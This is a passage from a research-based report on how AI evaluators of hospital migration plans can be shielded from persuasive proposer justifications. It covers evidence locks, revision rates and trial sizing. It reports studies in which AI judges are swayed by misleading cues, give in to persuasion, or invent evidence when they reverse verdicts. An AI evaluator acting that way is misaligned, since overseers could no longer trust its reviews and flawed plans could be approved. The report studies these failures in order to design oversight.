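| Several turns, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The models then had the same information as in the single prompt, plus their own earlier attempts, and still scored 14 to 18 points lower. A case manager may therefore get worse answers by pasting the plan into an old conversation again than by starting a new call.

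Newer models have the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss shrank only from 39 to 33 percent, although some models lost just 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that GPT-5.2 fell from above 90 percent to 48.5 percent on four of the same tasks.

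Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, using rules it had learned from earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 percent. When they tried an ordinary summary with GPT-4o-mini, its score rose only from 53.6 to 54.7 percent. At the hospital, the plan, the facts and the first assessment already exist as files, so a program can copy them word for word into a new prompt instead of summarizing them.

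The loss may be smaller in plan review, because a good stage-one text contains everything the evaluator needs for a first judgment, while the early pieces in these experiments left out essential information. But if the justification reveals a new fact, such as the power cut, the evaluator is in the same position as the model that has just learned about the melting snowballs.

Review tasks also provide some weaker evidence. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for a second review in the session that had produced the text. But the fresh review was not clearly better than a single review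 in the original session, which scored 27.1 percent. The study is small, and Song had to discard one set of results because its records could not be verified.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that ten models, including GPT-5, tended to rate the same content more favorably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it was presented in a new call. An evaluator that continues the same conversation may likewise judge its first assessment more leniently.

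### Showing or hiding the first assessment

Using a new call doesn't settle whether the model should see its earlier verdict. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. They showed Gemma its first answer in half of the tests and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

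Gemma changed 13.1 percent of its answers when they were visible to it and 32.5 percent when they were hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39 percent and 85 percent. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer.

Some of these changes were reasonable, since advice from an accurate source should carry weight. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and q the accuracy of a source that disagrees. If the two make their errors independently, Bayes' rule puts the new confidence in the first answer at

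p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

This is below one half only when q is greater than p, so the model should switch only if the source is more reliable than its own answer. Advice that is right 50 percent of the time should have no effect. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to follow such advice unless its confidence was above 77 percent. For advice that is right 70 percent of the time, the threshold was 96 percent, when it should have been 70.

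Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have when its first answer was hidden, and 2.0 times as far when the answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the second figure after subtracting the confidence boost that came from showing the answer. Supporting advice had about the right effect.

Showing the first answer therefore raises the model's confidence, which helps offset the underconfidence caused by opposing advice. After such advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. But the boost does harm when there is no underconfidence to offset. With blank advice, showing the answer left Gemma's confidence 21 points too high.

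Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer depended on whether the answer was presented as its own. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it about as often as it changed a hidden answer. On an easy task, Gemma changed most of the wrong answers that the researchers had presented as its own, so it was not simply copying. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see.

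If the evaluator has rejected the hospital's plan, the justification is opposing advice. The advice in this experiment was only an answer and a claimed accuracy, so it resembles the proposer's "98 percent" more than the rehearsal log. If the first assessment is hidden from the model, such a claim could overturn a sound rejection. The model would also have no entries to keep or change, so it could not document a revision. The hospital should therefore show the model its first assessment and use other ways to guard against the model clinging to it.

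One sign of clinging is that a model labels a new fact as important but doesn't change its answer to reflect it. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark, gives models a conclusion and then adds information that should make them withdraw it. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95 percent of these additions as weakening the conclusion, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still followed only 20 percent of the time. A thinking mode reduced the problem in Qwen3-32B. The hospital's evaluator might similarly write that the power cut makes a failed copy more dangerous, then leave the probability of serious harm at 15 percent. A program can catch this by requiring a new value, or a reason for keeping the old one, whenever the model marks a fact as affecting an entry.

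Telling the model to think again would be the wrong way to stop it from clinging to its first assessment. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five language models answer questions, then showed them their own answers and let them revise without any new information. When the task was to guess a film rating from a review, revising reduced people's squared error by 18 percent on average but increased every model's, by 5 to 29 percent. On multiple-choice math questions, people improved by 6 percent, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Tests with two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern. An evaluator should therefore reopen its assessment only when a release contains something new.

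A new call to the same model does not provide an independent opinion either. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), a model answered questions first without reasoning and then with full reasoning, and it often reached the same wrong answer both times. The hospital's second evaluator should therefore be a different model or a person.

### The plan or frozen notes

The case manager could give the model only its notes from stage one instead of showing it the plan again. The model took those notes before seeing the justification, so the justification could not have influenced them. This is the idea behind an evidence lock. Two studies from 2026 tested such locks, and their results appear to conflict.

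Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare pairs of summaries. Labels indicated whether a language model or an older extraction program had written each summary. In most tests, the same language model had in fact written both as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. There were five labeling conditions:

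| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The labels designated as correct |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Labels that looked credible but carried no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones |

The evidence lock has three steps. First, the judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, but gives no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. Finally, it adds up the scores to reach a verdict and justifies it by referring to the notes.

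Tapwal and colleagues compared the lock with a direct verdict and with a prompt that listed the same criteria without the lock. The reveal-after condition is the closest to plan review, because the judge has already reached a verdict when new information arrives. The information in this test was irrelevant, so a good judge would have kept its verdict. In two further tests, they padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone. The table shows the range across the five models.

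| Method | Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | Shift toward the padded summary | Shift toward the confident summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76–85 percent | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Criteria without a lock | 76–82 percent | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Evidence lock | 5–22 percent | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

Listing criteria without locking the notes made the judges more vulnerable to padding and tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a confident tone earns extra credit under criteria such as fluency. A proposer that writes assertively could earn the same extra credit if the hospital's checklist includes an entry like "clarity of the plan".

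The lock's advantage is probably smaller than these figures imply. Without labels, locked judges answered "Tie" for 82 to 94 percent of the pairs, while direct judges never did. Most of those ties were right, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that always answered "Tie" would never change its verdict or favor a padded summary, so these tests don't show whether a locked judge can recognize a better summary. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and published no confidence intervals. Their definitions also conflict on which summary the swapped labels favored, so their separate label-following scores are hard to interpret.

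In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested stronger models on pairs of answers where people had preferred one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each judged 1,500 pairs from three datasets, using four methods and seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments. In the structured method, the model listed criteria and evidence and gave its verdict in a single call. With the evidence lock, the model wrote the notes in one call and gave its verdict in a second, where it saw only those notes.

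| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, structured method | 76.0 percent | 75.6 percent |
| Agreement with people, evidence lock | 71.7 percent | 70.0 percent |
| Change in agreement, with 95 percent interval | −4.3 points (−5.7 to −2.8) | −5.6 points (−7.0 to −4.2) |
| Change in how often swapping the answers altered the verdict | +9.5 points | +8.0 points |

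The lock lowered agreement for both models on all three datasets compared with an ordinary verdict. The structured method did about as well as an ordinary verdict, so writing down evidence did not cause the drop. Taking notes on each answer in a separate call also lowered agreement, to 67.3 percent for Claude and 69.2 percent for GPT-5.

Singh attributes the worse results to omissions in the notes, which the model can't fill in once it no longer has access to the answers. This is plausible, but the lock also added a call and froze the notes, so the experiment can't show which change made the results worse.

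Suppose the hospital's plan starts the move only "if Friday's backup is complete". The evaluator sees nothing wrong with this condition and leaves it out of its notes. The justification then mentions that backups now run until Sunday. To see that the move would never start, the evaluator needs the plan as well as its notes.

### How both results can hold

Tapwal and colleagues measured resistance to irrelevant cues, whereas Singh measured agreement with people when nobody had added a misleading cue. Frozen notes can filter out labels and tone, which helps when there is a misleading cue to remove. When there isn't one, the notes do harm because they can also lose details that matter.

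The two studies also treated ties differently. Most of the pairs in the first study were equally good, so a cautious judge looked accurate. Every pair in Singh's study had a preferred answer, so a tie always counted as a failure to agree. If locks make judges more cautious, they would make judges look better in the first study and worse in Singh's. This is a guess, because Singh doesn't report how often the judges answered "Tie".

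The two studies also restricted their judges differently. Tapwal and colleagues told their judges to score from the notes alone, but the prompt they printed still contained the document, both summaries and their labels. Singh removed the original answers altogether. The sealed notes may therefore provide the protection, and the missing source may cause the loss, but no experiment has separated the two effects.

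The hospital can keep both the sealed notes and the plan, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Singh also recommends letting the final judge see the notes alongside the original answers. If the hospital did have to choose, the formula used for the radiologists would apply. Suppose that deciding from notes alone lowers accuracy by 5 points in an ordinary review, roughly as in Singh's study, and raises it by 20 points, an invented figure, when the justification contains a misleading cue. Notes alone would then be better if more than 5 / (20 + 5), or 20 percent, of justifications contained such a cue. Most justifications probably do, because they are written to win approval.

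### A recommended arrangement

For the hospital, the process could work as follows:

1. The evaluator writes the first assessment in one call. A program seals it and ends the session.
2. For each release, the program starts a new call. The prompt contains the complete stage-one text, the first assessment with its quotations, any later revisions, all the material released so far with the results of checks, and the rules for revision.
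3. The evaluator returns only its changes, each with the entry, the new value, the cause and the supporting passage. The program adds them to the log and leaves the first assessment as it was.
4. After the facts and arguments are out, the program makes a comparison call. The model receives the same material without any earlier assessment and fills in the record from scratch.
5. If the comparison leads to a different verdict, the case goes to the second evaluator.

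The second-stage prompt leaves out the earlier conversation and the model's reasoning. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model can later mistake for the user's requirements. If the model guessed in stage one that a technician would be on call on Sunday, it should not treat that guess as a fact in stage two.

Asking only for changes also stops the model from replacing its reasons without saying so. Tapwal and colleagues found that judges' explanations changed considerably between conditions even when their verdicts stayed the same. If the hospital's evaluator had to write the whole assessment again, it might keep the 0 for recovery but drop the quotation that supports it.

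The program can label the record "the sealed first assessment" without naming an author. Falsely attributing it to another model might make the reviewing model less likely to stick to it when it shouldn't, but would probably also remove the resistance to unsupported claims that comes with that tendency.

The comparison call uses the two opposite errors that Kumaran and colleagues found. An evaluator that sees its first verdict tends to keep it, and one that doesn't is easier to sway. If the evaluator and the comparison call both reject the plan, the rejection is unlikely to result only from the evaluator's tendency to keep its first verdict. If the evaluator stays at 2 and the comparison call gives a 4, somebody has to find out whether the evaluator kept its score too readily or the comparison call was swayed too easily. The comparison call should not include the proposer's confidence or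 earlier reviews, since a model that can't see a first verdict is especially sensitive to them.

No study has tested this arrangement as a whole, and none has tested any part of it on plans. The table shows which parts have evidence from other tasks and which are inferences.

| Part | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New call with all the material in one prompt | Tested on other tasks | Laban and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, on code, databases and math; weaker support from Song |
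| Plan still available at the verdict | Tested on other tasks, but together with other changes | Singh, on pairs of answers |
| Sealed notes with quotations | Tested on small models | Tapwal and colleagues, on summaries |
| No request to reconsider without new material | Tested on other tasks | Tao and colleagues, on film ratings and math |
| First assessment visible | Inferred | Kumaran and colleagues found errors in both directions |
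| Evaluator returns only its changes | Inferred | Tapwal and colleagues, on explanations that changed without the verdict |
| Program checks that relevant facts change entries | Inferred | *DERELAB*, on conclusions that models failed to withdraw |
| Comparison call without the first assessment | Inferred | Kumaran and colleagues |

If the evaluator is an agent with its own tools, it may also carry information outside the prompt, for example in files it saved during stage one. The program should give each new call an empty workspace and copy in only what the sealed record cites, such as the calculation that copying the database takes about three hours.

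## Testing whether the procedure works

A search of AI research preprints in December 2026 found no direct test of the full procedure on AI-written plans. A journal in another field may have published one. For now, a hospital that wants to know whether two-stage review improves its reviews of plans has to run its own trial.

### The nearest experiments

The closest study with people is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the plan and the resulting draft were, answered a question about the plan, and rated both again. Depending on their group, they had to say what a step assumed,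 what would happen if a key step failed, or both. A control group got no question.

People asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors and people asked about failure missed the most, but neither group differed clearly from the control group. Nobody read a justification between the two ratings, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a justification would have had.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people rated their trust in an AI planner after seeing its plan, then learned whether the plan was correct. In one condition, they also received an explanation. That explanation accompanied the right answer, whereas a planner's justification may argue for a wrong one.

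Two studies gave language-model judges different amounts of information, but not in stages. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had judges look for harm in the finished work of AI agents. Some judges read the agent's record of its actions and its final message, some had tools to inspect the resulting files and systems, and some had both. On 150 cases, judges with both made fewer checks than judges with only tools (7 on average, compared with 18) and missed more harm. Showing a justification from the start might likewise lead an evaluator to check less, so a trial should record the number of checks as well as the verdicts.

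Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate the same answers with and without other people's supposed opinions on the question. The opinions shifted different models' ratings in opposite directions, so a hospital can't rely on another team's result for a different model. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate an answer blind and then report whether the extra material changes the rating, but leave this to future work.

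### Three arms and four kinds of plan

The hospital's trial needs three arms, which differ in when the evaluator sees the justification:

1. From the start, together with the plan.
2. Never.
3. After a sealed first assessment.

Comparing reviewers in the staged arm with reviewers who see the plan and its justification together measures the effect of order. A second comparison, with reviewers who never see the justification, tests whether it is worth reading.

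Every arm should use the same model, assessment form and stage-one facts. The arm that sees the justification from the start should also get the results of the case manager's fact checks. Otherwise the staged arm may do better only because the case manager checked the proposer's claims.

The evaluator in the staged arm also judges each plan more than once, and a second look can change verdicts by itself. The hospital can measure this effect by asking the evaluator in the never-shown arm to judge again with no new material. Guerra and colleagues used the same kind of control when they had models answer a question twice. If the evaluator is a language model, the first assessments from the staged arm can also serve as the first assessments for the never-shown arm, because the prompt is identical. If the evaluators are people, the never-shown arm needs a separate group, because someone who expects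 a second chance may be less careful the first time.

Every plan in the trial needs a known answer. Past migrations are realistic, but their outcomes can mislead because a good plan can fail through bad luck. Planted flaws give a clearer answer if someone traces each flaw to a constraint it violates. Another language model's opinion is a poor substitute for a known answer. The open-weight judges that Guerra and colleagues tested gave known-correct answers a high rating 97.5 percent of the time with the answer key, but only 73 percent of the time without it.

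The trial should include sound plans as well as flawed ones, because an evaluator that rejects everything would get a perfect score on flawed plans alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), different ways of presenting AI advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. The trial could use the design from *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which students received four sound and four flawed AI suggestions in mixed order, with the sound and flawed ones addressing corresponding parts of their research proposals.

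A test of plan review also needs to vary the quality of the justification separately from the quality of the plan. If good plans always had good justifications, an evaluator could score well by judging only the writing. For example, a flawed migration plan might omit the step that compares the number of appointments before and after copying, but be justified persuasively by the true statement that the copying tool reported no errors in rehearsal. A sound plan might come with only two vague sentences about best practice.

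### Helpful and harmful revisions

Final accuracy alone doesn't show what the evaluator did with the justification. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) separates the two directions in which a model can change its answer. Applied to plan review, the definitions are:

helpful revision rate = P(final verdict right | first verdict wrong)

harmful revision rate = P(final verdict wrong | first verdict right)

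Suppose the hospital tests its evaluator on 200 plans, and 150 of the first verdicts are right. After reading the justifications, the evaluator corrects 20 of the 50 wrong verdicts and changes 12 of the 150 right verdicts to wrong ones. The helpful revision rate is 20/50, or 40 percent, and the harmful rate is 12/150, or 8 percent. The evaluator ends with 150 + 20 − 12 = 158 right verdicts, compared with 152 when it sees the justification from the start.

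Whether revision helps depends on how good the first verdicts are. Let a be the share of first verdicts that are right, k the helpful rate and h the harmful rate. Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × k is greater than a × h, or

k / h > a / (1 − a)

Reading the justifications improves an evaluator that starts at 75 percent accuracy only if the helpful rate is more than three times the harmful rate, and here it is five times as high. An evaluator that starts at 90 percent needs a ratio above nine. With the same two rates on 200 plans, that evaluator would correct 8 wrong verdicts and reverse about 14 right ones, so a better evaluator could lose accuracy by reading the justifications.

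The hospital should also break the results down by kind of plan. The table divides the same invented figures into four groups of 50.

| Plan | Justification | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | 38 | 9 | 0 | 47 |
| Sound | Poor | 38 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| Flawed | Good | 37 | 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Flawed | Poor | 37 | 8 | 0 | 45 |

This evaluator mostly follows the quality of the justification. It improves when a sound plan has a good justification or a flawed plan has a poor one, and gets worse in the other two groups. For flawed plans with good justifications, its false acceptance rate rises from 26 to 38 percent.

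A capable proposer will probably write a good justification for every plan, so the two rows with good justifications are the most realistic. In those rows, right verdicts rise from 75 to 78 out of 100 and wrong rejections fall from 12 to 3, but wrong approvals rise from 13 to 19. If a wrong approval does four times as much harm as a wrong rejection, harm rises from 64 to 79 units. On these figures, the hospital would do better to stop at the first assessment.

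Both rates also matter when the hospital compares safeguards, because two safeguards can reduce harmful reversals equally but differ in their effect on helpful ones. Brown and colleagues, who gave tool-using judges a false expert opinion, tested two measures that each cut harmful reversals from 18 to 16 percent. A checklist that made the judge cite evidence for every requirement also cut helpful reversals from 30 to 19 percent, while a second pass that overturned rejections that lacked a specific observed failure left helpful reversals at 29 percent.

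People can have high rates of switching to an AI's suggestion both when it is right and when it is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and chose again. In one group, those who initially disagreed with the AI switched 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent when it was wrong.

### How many plans a trial needs

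In the invented trial, the staged arm judges 158 of the 200 plans correctly and the arm that sees everything at once judges 152 correctly, a gain of 3 percentage points. Suppose they disagree on 36 plans, and the staged arm is right on 21 of these and wrong on 15.

McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 36 disagreements, because plans that both arms judge rightly or both judge wrongly don't show which arm is better. If the arms were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that either arm is better. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the split would have to be at least 25 to 11.

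Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for the number of plans such a test needs. Let d be the share of plans on which the arms disagree and g the true gain in accuracy. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided 5 percent test,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

With d = 0.18 and g = 0.03, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.1791 / 0.0009, or about 1,560, so the hospital should use roughly 1,600 plans. A trial with 200 plans would reliably detect only gains of about 8 percentage points or more.

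Power calculators can underestimate the sample size needed here. Kotawala found that three common formulas and tools give about half the required number when someone applies a standard correction for pairing to a figure meant for separate groups.

The disagreement rate affects the number of plans needed almost as much as the gain does. If the arms disagreed on only 6 percent of plans, about 515 plans would be enough. The hospital won't know this rate in advance, but it can count disagreements partway through, without looking at which arm is ahead, and recalculate how many plans it needs. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) works out this kind of check for medical trials.

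The formula also assumes that the plans are independent. If the hospital makes four versions of each of 50 migrations, the resulting 200 plans may provide little more information than 50 unrelated ones. When Kotawala accounted for similarities among questions on the same subject, the number of close model rankings that a large benchmark could not resolve rose from four of nine to six.

A trial with human reviewers would have to be larger still, because assigning different people to each arm loses the benefit of pairing. Detecting a rise from 76 to 79 percent would then take about 3,040 judgments per arm, before allowing for differences between reviewers.

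Few hospitals can assemble 1,600 migration plans with known answers. Several could pool theirs, or one could test a narrower question, such as whether good justifications make the evaluator approve flawed plans. In the table, 7 verdicts on such plans got worse and 1 got better, which is suggestive but could be chance. With 100 such plans and the same rates, the split would be 14 to 2. A split that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time if revisions were as likely to help as to harm.

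Even if a small trial produces no harmful revisions, the procedure could still cause them fairly often. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, a protocol for evaluating AI systems, calculate that a failure rate of up to 14 percent is compatible with no failures in 20 cases. They also report separately the cases that the evaluator could not judge, and the hospital should do the same.

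Before the first run, the hospital should register the plans, the arms, the main comparison, the stopping rule and the analysis, much as Ning and colleagues require for audits of AI research agents. The choice of analysis can decide the result. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people asked about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures but came last after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks.

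Faults in a trial's materials also affect its results. If a reader can guess the proposer's recommendation from the stage-one text, the evaluator in the staged arm has already seen part of the justification. A different reading order is also unlikely to help much if the evaluator cannot solve the tasks itself.

### Warning signs in use

Once the procedure is running, the hospital will rarely know which verdicts were right, but it can still find signs of a problem in the review log.

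| Sign | Less worrying cause | More worrying cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty first assessments | The stage-one text lacks necessary facts | The evaluator waits for the justification before thinking | Plant an obvious flaw and see whether the first assessment mentions it |
| No revisions at all | The justifications contain nothing new | The evaluator clings to its verdict, or the software never delivers the justification | Release a confirmed fact that should change an entry |
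| Revisions nearly always favor the proposer | Stage one leaves out facts that support sound plans | The evaluator gives in to persuasion | Test flawed plans with good justifications |
| Identical reasons across cases | The plans share a real fault, such as having no way back | The evaluator fills in a template | Swap the justifications of two cases and see whether the reasons change |

A program that checks whether every field has an entry will miss many assessments with no real content. In *WingBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for better designs, 20 of 120 planning rationales contained the word "placeholder", and valid structured output did not guarantee a usable plan. The hospital can search for such words and check that each score comes with a quotation from the stage-one text, but somebody should also read a sample of the assessments.

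A lack of recorded revisions may be due to a simple software fault. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a count of a judge's verdicts that showed 190 "correct", 10 retractions and no "incorrect". The researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts, so they knew the count was wrong. Their program searched each verdict for the word "correct", which also appears inside "incorrect". A similar program at the hospital could read "not approved" as "approved" in both stages and record no change.

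Revisions in the proposer's favor are hard to interpret unless the right answers are known. In the invented trial, 16 of the 17 revisions that followed good justifications favored the proposer, but nine of those corrected a wrong rejection and seven approved a flawed plan. The hospital should therefore keep slipping test plans with known answers into ordinary reviews after the trial ends.

When a test plan exposes a harmful revision, the case manager can compare the evaluator's records from before and after the reveal. Brown and colleagues sorted harmful reversals by cause in this way. Some judges deferred to the supposed expert, some invented evidence or a requirement, and some stopped looking too early. The last two causes made up a larger share of the smaller models' failures. Stricter rules on the reasons for a revision might help with deference, but if an evaluator invents evidence,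 someone needs to check its quotations.

### Calls, tokens and reviewer time

Staging uses more tokens than a single verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Singh measured an average of 1,279 output tokens for an ordinary verdict and 1,864 for a structured one. The evidence lock used 4,183 tokens over two calls, and a three-call version used 6,825.

The hospital's procedure takes six calls per plan: one for the first assessment, four for the releases and one for the comparison without the first assessment. The trial adds one call for the arm that gets everything at once and one for the second look without new material. At eight calls per plan, 1,560 plans take 12,480 calls. If each call produces 2,000 output tokens, at an assumed price of $15 per million, the output would cost about $375.

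An evaluator that investigates with tools costs more. In the study by Setia and colleagues, a GPT-4.1 judge with tools alone took about 26 steps and 90 seconds per case and cost about 51 cents, while a DeepSeek model did the same job for 4 cents. At the higher price, investigating every call in the hospital's trial would cost about $6,300. A small trial can still be very cheap. The experiments in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* cost about £27 altogether.

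Paying people is the larger expense. Ghosh and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour, and five tasks with surveys took about an hour. At that rate, three arms of 3,040 judgments each would take 1,824 hours and cost £22,800. A trial with hospital staff would cost more, because they earn more than online participants. Either kind of trial would also need time for writing the plans and for planting and confirming the flaws.

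In routine use, the hospital should also log the case manager's time. In the invented trial, staging led to 6 fewer mistakes in 200 plans than showing everything at once, or about one fewer per 33 plans. If staging adds two hours of staff time per plan, avoiding one mistake takes about 67 extra hours, which is another reason to reserve staging for plans that are hard to undo.
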